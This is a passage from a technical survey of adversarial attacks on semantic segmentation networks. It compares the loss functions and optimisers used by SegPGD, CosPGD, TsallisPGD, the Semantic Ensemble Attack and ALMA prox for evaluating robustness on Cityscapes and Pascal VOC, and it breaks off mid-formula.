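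Arnab and colleagues suspected that training on Cityscapes might make the networks' weights more sensitive to a single large step, because its images vary less than everyday photographs and many of its labels describe surfaces such as road and sky instead of separate objects. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the iterations did worse. Both methods can change each pixel value by up to ε, and 36 steps of one level are enough to reach any image that FGSM can reach at ε = 32. If I-FGSM ends with a less damaging image, it has missed a more damaging one within its reach. It may have settled at a lower loss, or it may have reached a higher loss by increasing the error on pixels that were already misclassified, which doesn't lower the IoU.

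The reversal matters little in practice, because it appears mainly in scores below the roughly 10% that a fixed template achieves. It matters more for measuring robustness, because an iterative attack that does worse than its own first step is not a reliable measure of how much a network can withstand.

### Why segmentation seemed harder to fool

Arnab and colleagues called segmentation a more complex task than classification and wrote that several findings about classifiers did not carry over to it. They did not conclude that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers, but Matyasko and colleagues cite them when writing that the early studies created this "mistaken belief". In Arnab and colleagues' own tests, untargeted FGSM at ε = 0.25 reduced every network's IoU on Cityscapes by at least a sixth.

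Readers had understandable reasons to think that segmentation networks were harder to attack than classifiers. Xie and colleagues described segmentation and detection as "much more difficult" to attack, because so many predictions have to change at once. Metzen and colleagues supposed that fewer perturbations would work than for a classifier, since neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping parts of the image and the attacker can't change them independently. The scores also seemed to support this view. A classifier's answer for an image is either right or wrong, but a segmentation network can be wrong about only some of the pixels, so a PSPNet that still scores 40% at ε = 1 looks as if it has partly resisted the attack.

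That 40% came from an attack with two steps. Matyasko and colleagues later attacked a PSPNet on Cityscapes with 300 steps of PGD and the same plain cross-entropy loss:

| Budget ε | Steps in Arnab's I-FGSM | mIoU after I-FGSM | mIoU after 300 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 74.4% | 68.6% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 58.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 40.2% | 1.0% |

The two experiments differ in more than the number of steps. Arnab's PSPNet has 101 layers in its base network and Matyasko's has 50. Arnab and colleagues shrank the images, while Matyasko and colleagues cropped them and adjusted the step size during the run. These differences could explain some of the fall from 40% to 1%, but hardly all of it. Both experiments used the same loss function, so it cannot explain any of the fall.

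Matyasko and colleagues also blame the loss function. They argue that plain cross-entropy makes the attack converge so slowly that it needs hundreds of iterations. They credit SegPGD, a 2022 attack that weights correctly and incorrectly classified pixels differently, with showing that segmentation models are as vulnerable as classifiers. Ruining a whole segmentation map does take more work than changing one label, but it was a mistake to treat that work as protection, because an attacker with the model's weights can easily run 300 steps instead of two.

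The revision does not undermine the hidden pedestrians, the 4.1% after Dense Adversary Generation or the ways around the CRF and the JPEG compression, because a weak attack that succeeds still proves that the network is vulnerable. Arnab's rankings of architectures are less secure, because they depend on how well each network still performed after a few attack steps. ResNet's advantage over VGG shrank from 12 points under FGSM to 4 under ten steps of I-FGSM, and 300 steps might eliminate it.

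## Why plain PGD wastes effort on segmentation, and the losses that correct it

Plain PGD needs hundreds of steps to ruin a segmentation map because much of each step goes into pixels the network already mislabels. Croce, Singh and Hein (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attribute this waste to how the pixels' gradients add up. Several research groups have kept the PGD update but replaced the loss so that mislabelled pixels count for less.

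### How wrong pixels take over the gradient

The attacker follows the gradient of the total loss, which is a sum over all pixels a and classes k:

∇ₓL = Σₐ Σₖ (∂L/∂uₐₖ) · ∇ₓuₐₖ

Here uₐₖ is the logit that the network computes for class k at pixel a. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓuₐₖ, depends only on the network, but the attacker can change ∂L/∂uₐₖ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit, by choosing a different loss.

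A function called softmax turns a pixel's scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). If y is the true class, the cross-entropy of that pixel is

−log p_y = −u_y + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to u_y is p_y − 1. With p for the probability of the true class, its size is 1 − p, the quantity that nearly vanished at CRF-RNN's most confident pixels.

A pixel that the network still labels correctly, with p = 0.9, contributes 0.1, while one that it already labels wrongly, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99. The second pixel contributes almost ten times as much, although the attacker has nothing more to gain from it.

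The other classes' scores also contribute, each with a slope equal to its own probability, but they hardly change the comparison between the two pixels. For K classes, Croce and colleagues show that the squared length of a pixel's whole gradient lies between K/(K−1) · (1−p)² and (1−p)² + (1−p). The upper bound is loose, since the squared length is at most 2(1−p)², which it reaches when a single wrong class holds all the remaining probability. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the length is therefore between 1.03 and 1.41 times 1 − p, and the wrong pixel's gradient is 7 to 14 times as long as the correct one's.

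If every pixel's scores were equally sensitive to the image, wrong pixels of this kind would outweigh the correct ones once they covered 9% of it. If the correct pixels were at p = 0.99, 1% would be enough.

PGD then keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, so the weaker side has no influence on the step. Suppose that brightening one colour value would raise the loss at 80 correct pixels, while darkening it would raise the loss at 20 wrong ones. Each correct pixel contributes 0.1 to the gradient and each wrong one contributes 0.99, so the totals are 80 × 0.1 = 8 for brightening and 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 for darkening. The attack darkens the value by a full step, which slightly lowers the loss at the 80 correct pixels. This conflict can't arise in a classifier, which has only one output per image.

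The size of the loss is also misleading, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Lowering the true-class probability of a misclassified pixel from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6. Lowering that of a correctly classified pixel from 0.9 to 0.5, below which it is likely to flip, raises the loss by only 0.59. The first change is useless to the attack but adds more than seven times as much loss as the second, so a program that keeps the image with the highest loss may not keep the one with the most misclassified pixels.

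In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked a PSPNet and, at every step, summed the losses of the correctly and wrongly classified pixels separately. The wrongly classified pixels accounted for most of the total loss.

### Separate weights for correct and wrong pixels

Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, leaves pixels that are already misclassified out of the loss. Gu and colleagues found that this works poorly because some of those pixels return to their true class after a few steps. A step that flips new pixels also shifts the scores of those already flipped, and a loss that ignores the flipped pixels does nothing to keep them misclassified.

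SegPGD therefore gives the two groups separate weights and changes these during the run:

L = ((1 − λ)/N) · Σ over correct pixels of Lⱼ + (λ/N) · Σ over wrong pixels of Lₖ

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

Here Lⱼ and Lₖ are the cross-entropies of single pixels, N is the number of pixels, t is the current step and T the number of steps. Before each step, the attacker runs the network and sorts the pixels again into correct and incorrect ones. λ starts at 0, so only correct pixels count, and rises to almost ½, where both groups have almost the same weight and the attack is close to plain PGD.

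In a run of 100 steps, the two example pixels would contribute the following amounts if their probabilities stayed the same:

| Step | λ | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| 51 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.051 | 0.490 |

By step 20, the wrong pixel again outweighs the correct one, so for the remaining four fifths of the run SegPGD has a milder form of the fault it was meant to correct. This happens because λ depends on whether a pixel is wrong, not on how wrong it is. Among the wrong pixels, one at p = 0.01 still counts for more than one at p = 0.4, which has only just flipped and is much more likely to flip back.

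Gu and colleagues also tried holding λ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for the whole run, but the rising schedule lowered the mIoU further. They argue that if the weight on misclassified pixels stays low once most of the image is misclassified, some of those pixels return to the correct class. Logarithmic and exponential schedules with the same endpoints worked about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape seems to matter little.

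SegFGSM applies the same loss in a single step. With t = 1, the formula gives λ = 0, so the attack ignores pixels that are already misclassified. (The paper prints λ = 1 here, which contradicts its own formula.) Ignoring these pixels is less risky than in a multi-step attack, because no later step can make them correct again.

### What SegPGD's convergence argument proves

Gu and colleagues support the method with what they call a convergence analysis. They measure progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the total loss.

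Gu and colleagues' argument is strongest for the first step, where λ is 0. There, SegPGD follows only the gradient from correctly classified pixels, while plain PGD also follows the gradient from pixels the network misclassified on the clean image. Gu and colleagues assume that these misclassified pixels are generally insensitive to small adversarial changes and so stay wrong under either method. If so, ignoring them does no harm, and SegPGD should flip more of the correct pixels.

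This assumption is compatible with raising λ later because wrong pixels can recover, as the two claims concern different pixels. The model may be confident in its errors on the clean image, whereas a pixel that the attack has just flipped often lies close to the decision boundary between two classes.

Another assumption is that raising the loss on correctly classified pixels causes more of them to be misclassified. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a step can raise the loss by lowering the correct-class probability of many pixels from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing any labels. The gradient is also reliable only for small changes, and the experiments used a step of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is a third of the perturbation budget.

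From the second step on, the two attacks work on different images, so comparing their weights no longer shows which one has more wrong pixels. For these later steps, Gu and colleagues argue only that more weight on correct pixels should produce more errors. They prove neither a rate of convergence nor a limit. A standard convergence theorem would be hard to apply because the loss changes at every step, as λ changes and the pixels are re-sorted.

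The main support is therefore experimental. Gu and colleagues measured the share of misclassified pixels at each step and found it was higher for SegPGD than for plain PGD after the same number of steps. They also ran both attacks with up to 100 steps on eight models, covering two architectures, two datasets, and both ordinary and adversarial training. SegPGD reduced mIoU more than PGD did. These results are good evidence that SegPGD is faster on networks of this type, but "convergence" is too strong a word for what the argument shows.

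### A weight that changes smoothly

SegPGD's weight for a pixel jumps when the pixel switches between correctly and incorrectly classified. In the first step, a pixel gets full weight if its true class scores highest, even by a tiny margin, and no weight otherwise. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2024) replaces the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between a pixel's prediction and its label.

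As Croce and colleagues write out the method, the attacker first puts each score through a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The label is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The cosine similarity of the two lists then reduces to

weight = σ(u_y) / √(σ(u₁)² + σ(u₂)² + … + σ(u_K)²)

and this weight multiplies the pixel's cross-entropy.

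With three classes, scores of 2, −0.89 and −0.89 give the first class a probability of 0.9. If that class is the true one, the pixel's weight is 0.91 and its contribution is 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091. For the misclassified pixel, suppose the true class scores −2.59 and the others score 2 and −2.59, so that p is 0.01. Its weight is then 0.08 and its contribution 0.078. The weighting has removed the imbalance of almost ten to one between the two pixels.

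But the result depends on the overall level of the scores. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every softmax probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The sigmoid treats each score separately, so the weights become 0.58 and 0.56. The wrong pixel now contributes more than nine times as much as the correct one, nearly the same ratio as under plain cross-entropy. Training with cross-entropy doesn't determine this overall level, so CosPGD could correct the imbalance well on one network and hardly at all on another that makes identical predictions. Using softmax probabilities instead of the sigmoid would avoid the problem.

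These figures also depend on the attacker treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. If the attacker differentiated the weight as well, the gradient would gain a term that works against the attack, because a pixel's weight falls as the pixel moves away from its label. In the simplest case, where the weight is p itself, the weighted loss −p · log p is largest at p = 0.37, so maximising it would pull pixels that had fallen below that value back up towards it.

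Agnihotri and colleagues justify the smooth weight by arguing that earlier attempts to spread an attack's effect beyond isolated pixels often made the optimisation unstable and therefore inefficient. They assume that scaling the loss more smoothly makes the search steadier. This is only partly true, because PGD then takes the sign of the gradient. If a gradient component is near zero, a tiny change can flip its sign and reverse a full step, even when the loss is smooth.

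The CosPGD paper reports that its attack outperformed the previous best attack on segmentation. The result supports the method as a whole but doesn't by itself show that the smooth weighting is the cause, since CosPGD also distributes weight among the pixels differently from SegPGD. A clearer advantage is that CosPGD also works on networks that estimate motion or depth, where an output can be slightly off, because its similarity score doesn't require sorting outputs into right and wrong.

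*Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes a related remedy that weights each pixel by the network's uncertainty. It can be added to existing untargeted attacks with little extra computation.

### Masked cross-entropy

Croce and colleagues returned to excluding misclassified pixels. Throughout the attack, their masked cross-entropy multiplies a pixel's loss by 1 if the network labels it correctly and by 0 otherwise. In the example, the correctly classified pixel contributes 0.1 and the misclassified one contributes nothing.

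This mask is the λ = 0 setting that Gu and colleagues had rejected. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, that pixels may flip back and the attack may oscillate, yet the mask was one of their most effective losses, especially at large budgets. They conjecture that a large budget lets the attack push pixels far past the class boundary, so later steps seldom bring them back. With a small budget, many flipped pixels remain near the boundary, and ignoring them weakens the attack more.

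Step size may also explain part of the disagreement. Gu and colleagues used a fixed step that lets a colour value cross its whole permitted range in six steps, so flipped pixels have many chances to flip back. Croce and colleagues used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size when progress stalls.

APGD measures progress by the value of the loss, which causes a problem when the loss is masked. Suppose a pixel is still classified correctly at p = 0.45 and contributes a loss of 0.80. If the next step lowers p to 0.40 and another class becomes more probable, the pixel's masked loss drops from 0.80 to 0, so misclassifying the pixel counts as a setback. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

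### Aiming at the mIoU

The losses so far give every correct pixel of the same confidence the same importance, which suits an attack on pixel accuracy. An attack on the mIoU should care more about rare classes. It can't target the mIoU directly, because the score combines counts from all test images while PGD works on one image at a time. Croce and colleagues instead derive an upper bound that splits into separate terms for each image:

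IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of the class's own pixels that the network finds. Its average over classes is never lower than the mIoU, so an attack that drives this average to zero also drives the mIoU to zero. In the earlier example with 80 road pixels, 15 car pixels and 5 erased pedestrian pixels, the class shares were 1, 0.8 and 0. Their mean is 60%, just above the mIoU of 57%.

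Each correctly labelled pixel adds 1/N_y to the sum of these shares, where N_y is the number of pixels in its class. The balanced masked loss therefore multiplies each pixel's masked cross-entropy by 1/N_y. In the example, one pedestrian pixel would count as much as 16 road pixels. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training images, so the attacker needs no statistics from the test set.

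The bound does not account for false positives. When an attack causes road pixels to be classified as "car", the bound includes the loss of correct road pixels but not the resulting drop in the IoU of the class "car". Attacking the balanced loss therefore approximates an attack on the mIoU closely, but not exactly.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The third loss that Croce and colleagues propose needs no mask. It measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. If P is the prediction, e the label and M = (P + e)/2, then

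JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(e‖M), with KL(A‖B) = Σₖ Aₖ log(Aₖ/Bₖ)

Because the label puts everything on one class, the result depends only on p:

JS = ½ log(2/(1 + p)) + ½ p log(2p/(1 + p)) + ½ (1 − p) log 2

This loss is 0 at p = 1 and log 2, about 0.69, at p = 0, which is the most any pixel can add. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 on an already misclassified pixel now raises the loss by 0.03, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 on a correctly classified pixel raises it by 0.18. With cross-entropy, the increases were 4.6 and 0.59, so the misclassified pixel raised the loss more.

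The gradient on the true class's score has size

½ · p · log((1 + p)/p) · (1 − p)

which is 0.034 for the correct example pixel and 0.023 for the wrong one. It tends to zero as p does, as Croce and colleagues prove. Its maximum is at about p = 0.32. Most of the effort therefore goes to contested pixels, including some that have already flipped and could easily flip back.

The divergence is therefore a compromise between plain cross-entropy and the mask. The same property would be a defect in training, because a network could hardly learn from its most confident errors, but it suits an attacker, who has nothing more to gain from pixels that are already misclassified with confidence.

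### TsallisPGD and the position of the peak

The Jensen-Shannon loss always peaks at the same probability. Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses in which the attacker can move the peak with a parameter q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

This is the Tsallis cross-entropy. As q approaches 1 it becomes ordinary cross-entropy, since p^(1−q) is then close to 1 + (1 − q) · log p. At q = 0 it is 1 − p, the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. The average of 1 − p over the image is a smooth counterpart of the pixel error rate, so it is much closer than ordinary cross-entropy to what an attacker wants to raise.

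Differentiating with respect to p gives

dL_q/dp = −p^(−q) = p^(1−q) · (−1/p)

The factor −1/p is the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy, so the new loss multiplies each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q). The slope on the true class's score changes from 1 − p to

g(p) = p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

For q < 1, the factor p^(1−q) is small at lost pixels and 1 − p is small at very secure ones, so the peak lies in between. To find it, take the logarithm, which has its maximum at the same place, and set its derivative to zero:

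log g = (1 − q) log p + log(1 − p)

(1 − q)/p − 1/(1 − p) = 0

(1 − q)(1 − p) = p

p = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

The second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so there is only one peak. Matyasko and colleagues derive the same position from a lower bound on the squared length of the whole gradient. This bound is a constant times g², so it peaks where g does. The length of the whole gradient can peak elsewhere if the remaining probability shifts between the wrong classes as p changes.

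The parameter has a drastic effect on the two example pixels:

| q | Factor | Peak at p = | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | p³ | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.000001 |
| −1 | p² | 0.67 | 0.081 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | p | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | √p | 0.33 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.990 |

Lowering q works by suppressing the competing contributions from misclassified pixels. It never raises a correctly classified pixel's contribution above its value under cross-entropy. The attack still wears down moderately confident pixels before the most confident ones, because at q = −2 a pixel at p = 0.75 contributes 0.105 and one at p = 0.99 contributes 0.010.

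### One value of q or a sweep

Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of q on three adversarially trained networks. These are the results for a PSPNet on Cityscapes, with budgets in brightness levels. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU under attack, and the network starts from 94.9% and 64.7% on clean images:

| q | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 63.6% / 34.9% | 28.6% / 16.1% | 5.4% / 3.4% |
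| −2 | 63.2% / 33.8% | 28.1% / 15.7% | 4.5% / 2.8% |
| −1 | 63.3% / 33.0% | 27.8% / 14.7% | 4.1% / 2.4% |
| 0 | 64.8% / 32.5% | 28.9% / 14.9% | 4.2% / 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 66.6% / 33.3% | 31.2% / 15.3% | 5.8% / 2.6% |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 72.3% / 35.3% | 43.0% / 21.0% | 17.8% / 7.2% |

The best value of q depends on the budget and on the measure of damage, but on this network replacing cross-entropy matters far more than fine-tuning q. Results differ by at most 2.4 points for q between −3 and 0, while cross-entropy leaves accuracy at least 8 points above the best setting at ε = 0.25 and about 14 to 15 points above it at the larger budgets. The choice of q mattered more on Pascal VOC at ε = 12, where accuracy was 31.5% at q = −1, 38.5% at q = 0.5 and 52.4% at q = 1.

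Combining the runs lowered the scores further. At ε = 1 on Cityscapes, accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 4.1% for the best single q. Matyasko and colleagues infer that different values of q expose different vulnerable groups of pixels. But the combination takes each attacked image whole from one of the runs, so its success directly shows only that the best q differs from image to image. It also requires several full runs.

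TsallisPGD raises q steadily during the attack to get some of this benefit from a single run. Matyasko and colleagues compared six sweeps of q on validation images, starting at −3, −2 or −1 and ending at 0.5 or 1. The sweep from −2 to 1 had the best average rank, and they used it unchanged for all networks and budgets. During this sweep, the peak moves from p = 0.75 to 0, and the run ends with plain cross-entropy, as SegPGD's does.

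SegPGD reaches that end much sooner than TsallisPGD. Under SegPGD, the wrong example pixel overtakes the correct one after less than a fifth of the run. Under TsallisPGD, this happens when q reaches 0.49, after 83% of the run (around step 250 of 300). Even then, the factor p^(1−q) gives a confidently misclassified pixel a different weight from one that has only just flipped, while λ gives both the same weight.

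It is less clear whether an attack should start with the more secure pixels, because all six sweeps moved in the same direction. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) uses the opposite order in its attack, EroSeg, which starts with correctly classified pixels of low confidence and spreads to more stable ones. The idea is that a segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so disturbing the low-confidence pixels first deprives the stable ones of that support.

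## White-box segmentation attacks compared on the same models

The published scores of these attacks are hard to compare because each paper used its own networks, number of iterations and step size. Matyasko and colleagues removed most of these differences by varying only the loss. They ran plain cross-entropy, SegPGD, CosPGD, the Jensen-Shannon loss, the masked loss and TsallisPGD for 300 iterations each, from a single random start, with APGD setting the step size.

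All six runs also followed a schedule from Croce and colleagues that starts with a larger budget than the attacker is finally allowed. For ε = 1, the attack runs 90 iterations at ε = 2, pulls every value back to within 1.5, runs another 90, pulls back to 1 and spends the last 120 within the true budget. Croce and colleagues had noticed that attacks with a small budget sometimes got stuck whatever the loss, but a larger budget reduced accuracy to zero, so the gradients were still useful. With the same total of 300 iterations, their schedule almost always did better than one long run at a fixed budget or three shorter runs from different starting points.

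### Six losses on Cityscapes

The street-scene part of the comparison covers a PSPNet with a 50-layer base in two versions, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with a method called DDC-AT. Without an attack, the normal network has a pixel accuracy of 95.3% and an mIoU of 68.6%, and the adversarially trained one has 94.9% and 64.7%. Each cell gives accuracy and then mIoU under attack, in per cent:

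| Loss | Normal, ε = 0.25 | Normal, ε = 0.5 | Normal, ε = 1 | Adv. trained, ε = 0.25 | Adv. trained, ε = 0.5 | Adv. trained, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.1 / 12.9 | 5.3 / 1.5 | 3.9 / 1.0 | 72.0 / 34.9 | 42.2 / 20.0 | 16.2 / 6.4 |
| SegPGD | 14.1 / 9.2 | 1.0 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 66.9 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 18.3 | 12.4 / 5.8 |
| CosPGD | 7.9 / 5.8 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 64.7 / 32.1 | 27.1 / 14.0 | 3.0 / 1.5 |
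| Jensen-Shannon | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 66.0 / 32.4 | 29.2 / 14.3 | 3.8 / 1.8 |
| Masked | 6.5 / 5.0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 63.7 / 32.8 | 26.2 / 13.9 | 2.7 / 1.6 |
| TsallisPGD | 7.2 / 5.6 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 62.9 / 32.8 | 27.3 / 14.1 | 4.1 / 2.1 |

On the normal network, the choice of loss matters only at the smallest budget, because from ε = 0.5 upwards even plain cross-entropy ruins the segmentation map. The choice matters much more on the adversarially trained network. At ε = 1, that network labels six times as many pixels correctly under the cross-entropy attack as under the masked-loss attack, so testing only with cross-entropy would overstate its robustness.

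At ε = 0.25 on the same network, the losses differ by 9 points in accuracy but by less than 3 in mIoU. The extra pixels misclassified with the better losses probably belong mostly to large classes such as road and building, where they barely change the average IoU over classes.

On Cityscapes, the masked loss does more damage than TsallisPGD in six of the 12 comparisons and ties with it in five. On the adversarially trained network, CosPGD also beats TsallisPGD in five of six comparisons, and TsallisPGD ranks fourth at ε = 1. Matyasko and colleagues write that their gains are most pronounced on adversarially trained models, which fits most of their results on other datasets but not those on this network. One possible cause is that the TsallisPGD loss turns into cross-entropy, by far the weakest loss here, at the end of the sweep.

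Cityscapes supplies 6 of the 21 settings in the study. The others use Pascal VOC and ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. Over all 21, TsallisPGD has the best average rank:

| Loss | Average rank by accuracy | Average rank by mIoU | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 39.5% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 32.2% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 31.0% |
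| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 29.8% |
| Masked | 2.43 | 2.76 | 29.5% |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 29.2% |

The last column is the mean of the 21 published accuracies. It shows much less decisive differences than the ranks, which ignore the size of each gap. On one adversarially trained Pascal VOC network at ε = 4, for example, all six losses leave between 88.7% and 89.2% of the pixels correct, so the masked loss ranks last despite being only half a point behind the best. TsallisPGD is the most consistent of the six because it avoids the masked loss's weakness at budgets that flip few pixels. But the large improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy, and the choice among the best three losses changes the mean by less than a point.

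Matyasko and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and included their own attack. They don't seem to have weakened the competing attacks, since their results for the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses on three of the networks are within a point of those Croce and colleagues had already published.

The Cityscapes scores cover only central crops of the camera images and only one architecture, which dates from 2017.

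Scores from the separate test of fixed q values also may not be comparable with those in the main comparison. At ε = 1 on the adversarially trained PSPNet, cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 17.8% in the fixed-q test and 16.2% in the main comparison. Matyasko and colleagues don't explain this 1.6-point gap, which is larger than the 1.4 points between the masked loss and TsallisPGD. Adding a fixed-q score to the main table could therefore change the ranking because of the unexplained gap rather than the strength of the attack.

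### How much the optimiser contributes

Croce and colleagues had already compared their losses with SegPGD and CosPGD in 2024 and reported much larger leads. Every attack had 300 iterations, but the optimisers differed. They ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget, and SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD and a fixed step. They reimplemented SegPGD and CosPGD, for which no code was available, and tuned the step at ε = 4 and ε = 8, then extrapolated it to the other budgets.

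Both groups attacked the same adversarially trained network on Pascal VOC, a UPerNet that Croce and colleagues had released. These are the accuracy and mIoU it kept at ε = 12:

| Attack | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 53.1 / 23.2 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 / 26.4 | 34.6 / 12.6 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 / 15.8 | 35.9 / 11.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 / 15.1 | 38.4 / 15.2 |
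| Masked | 31.5 / 10.3 | 31.5 / 10.1 |
| Balanced masked | 36.9 / 6.7 | – |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7 / 9.7 |

The Jensen-Shannon and masked losses had the same optimiser in both studies, and their results barely changed. CosPGD improved by 22 points with the newer optimiser, which cut the masked loss's lead over it from 25 points to 3. Most of the masked loss's apparent advantage therefore came from its optimiser. The accuracy ranking of the two older attacks also depends on the optimiser, since SegPGD leaves fewer correct pixels than CosPGD in the left column and more in the right. By mIoU, SegPGD does more damage in both. Plain cross-entropy with the newer optimiser did more damage than CosPGD with the old one.

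Matyasko and colleagues left out the balanced masked loss, which Croce and colleagues had designed to lower the mIoU by giving rare classes more weight. Across the three networks that both groups attacked, the balanced loss produced a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of nine settings. TsallisPGD therefore ranks first by mIoU only among the six losses that Matyasko and colleagues compared. Neither group ran the balanced loss on Cityscapes, where it might help because a few large classes cover most of the picture.

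### Combining attacks: the Semantic Ensemble Attack

Two attacks with the same average score may fail on different images. For example, attack A might leave 10% of the pixels correct in one image and 40% in another, while attack B leaves 30% and 20%. Each averages 25%. An attacker who runs both and keeps the more damaging result for each image gets 10% and 20%, an average of 15%. The network's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 15%, and a test with only one of the attacks would overstate it by at least 10 points.

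Croce and colleagues built the Semantic Ensemble Attack (SEA) on this principle. It runs 300 iterations with each of the masked, balanced masked and Jensen-Shannon losses, then takes the worst case. For pixel accuracy, it takes the worst result for each image, as in the example.

The mIoU is harder to minimise because it adds up pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing. Switching the attack on one image changes the numerators and denominators of several classes, so the best choice for that image depends on the choices for all the others. Trying every combination is infeasible, since three attacks and 500 images give 3⁵⁰⁰ combinations. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU. It then goes through the images in random order, switches an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall mIoU, and repeats until a whole round brings no improvement.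 Five to ten rounds are usually enough, and they take very little computation because the program only adds up stored pixel counts. The result may still be above the true minimum.

On the UPerNet at ε = 12, SEA left an accuracy of 28.1% and an mIoU of 5.5%. Croce and colleagues found that, by comparison, their runs of the older attacks CosPGD and SegPGD overstated the accuracy by 28.5 and 17.2 points. In stronger runs by Matyasko and colleagues, the overstatements fall to 6.5 and 7.8 points. These are still large errors for a network whose true accuracy under attack is at most 28.1%, though SEA used three times as many iterations.

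SEA gained more from combining different losses than from running each one longer. Raising the iterations per loss from 300 to 500 lowered the scores under SEA by only about 0.1 points. Adding the other two losses to the masked loss lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 28.1% and nearly halved the mIoU. But at ε = 4, where the network resists most of the attack, the ensemble improved on the best single loss by only 0.1 points.

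The most serious overstatement of robustness was for a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT on Pascal VOC. At ε = 2, it classified 7.1% of pixels correctly under CosPGD and 3.9% under SegPGD, but only 0.2% under SEA.

All three of SEA's attacks follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could make all three fail. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this and note that AutoAttack, the standard test for classifiers, includes a black-box attack for this reason. They left such an attack for segmentation to future work.

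They also ran SEA only on Pascal VOC and ADE20K. The closest result for street scenes comes from Matyasko and colleagues, who combined fixed-q runs on the adversarially trained PSPNet using SEA's selection method.

### Looking for the smallest perturbation: ALMA prox

The attacks above fix the budget and measure how many pixels stay correct. A minimum-norm attack fixes the damage and looks for the smallest budget that causes it. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, write the problem as

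minimise the largest |δᵢ|, subject to the condition that every pixel is misclassified

A full-size Cityscapes image has more than two million pixels, so an attack that aims to make every pixel wrong has to meet about two million conditions. A few pixels nearly always remain correctly classified, so in this comparison an attack counts as successful when 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong.

Their attack, ALMA prox, measures each condition with the ratio

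(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

which is positive while the pixel is correct and negative once it is wrong. If the scores are 4, 3 and 0 and the first class is true, the ratio is 1/4. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive one leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't have CosPGD's dependence on the overall level of the scores.

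ALMA prox gives each pixel its own penalty weight, which it raises or lowers after every iteration depending on whether the attack has succeeded on that pixel. A pixel that the attack has failed to change for many iterations therefore has a larger weight, whereas SegPGD and related losses weight a pixel only by its current state. Because the attack needs to succeed on only 99% of labelled pixels, it can ignore the most difficult ones. It ignores none in the first iteration and the most difficult 1% in the last, which stops their weights from growing without limit and enlarging the perturbation.

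Every iteration has two parts. A gradient step lowers the penalties, and a second step makes the perturbation smaller. Ordinary gradient descent is badly suited to this second part, because the size of a perturbation here is its largest value and the gradient of that ignores all the others. ALMA prox instead looks for a cap β, clips every value to the range from −β to β, and chooses β to minimise

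½ · (sum of the squared amounts cut off) + λβ

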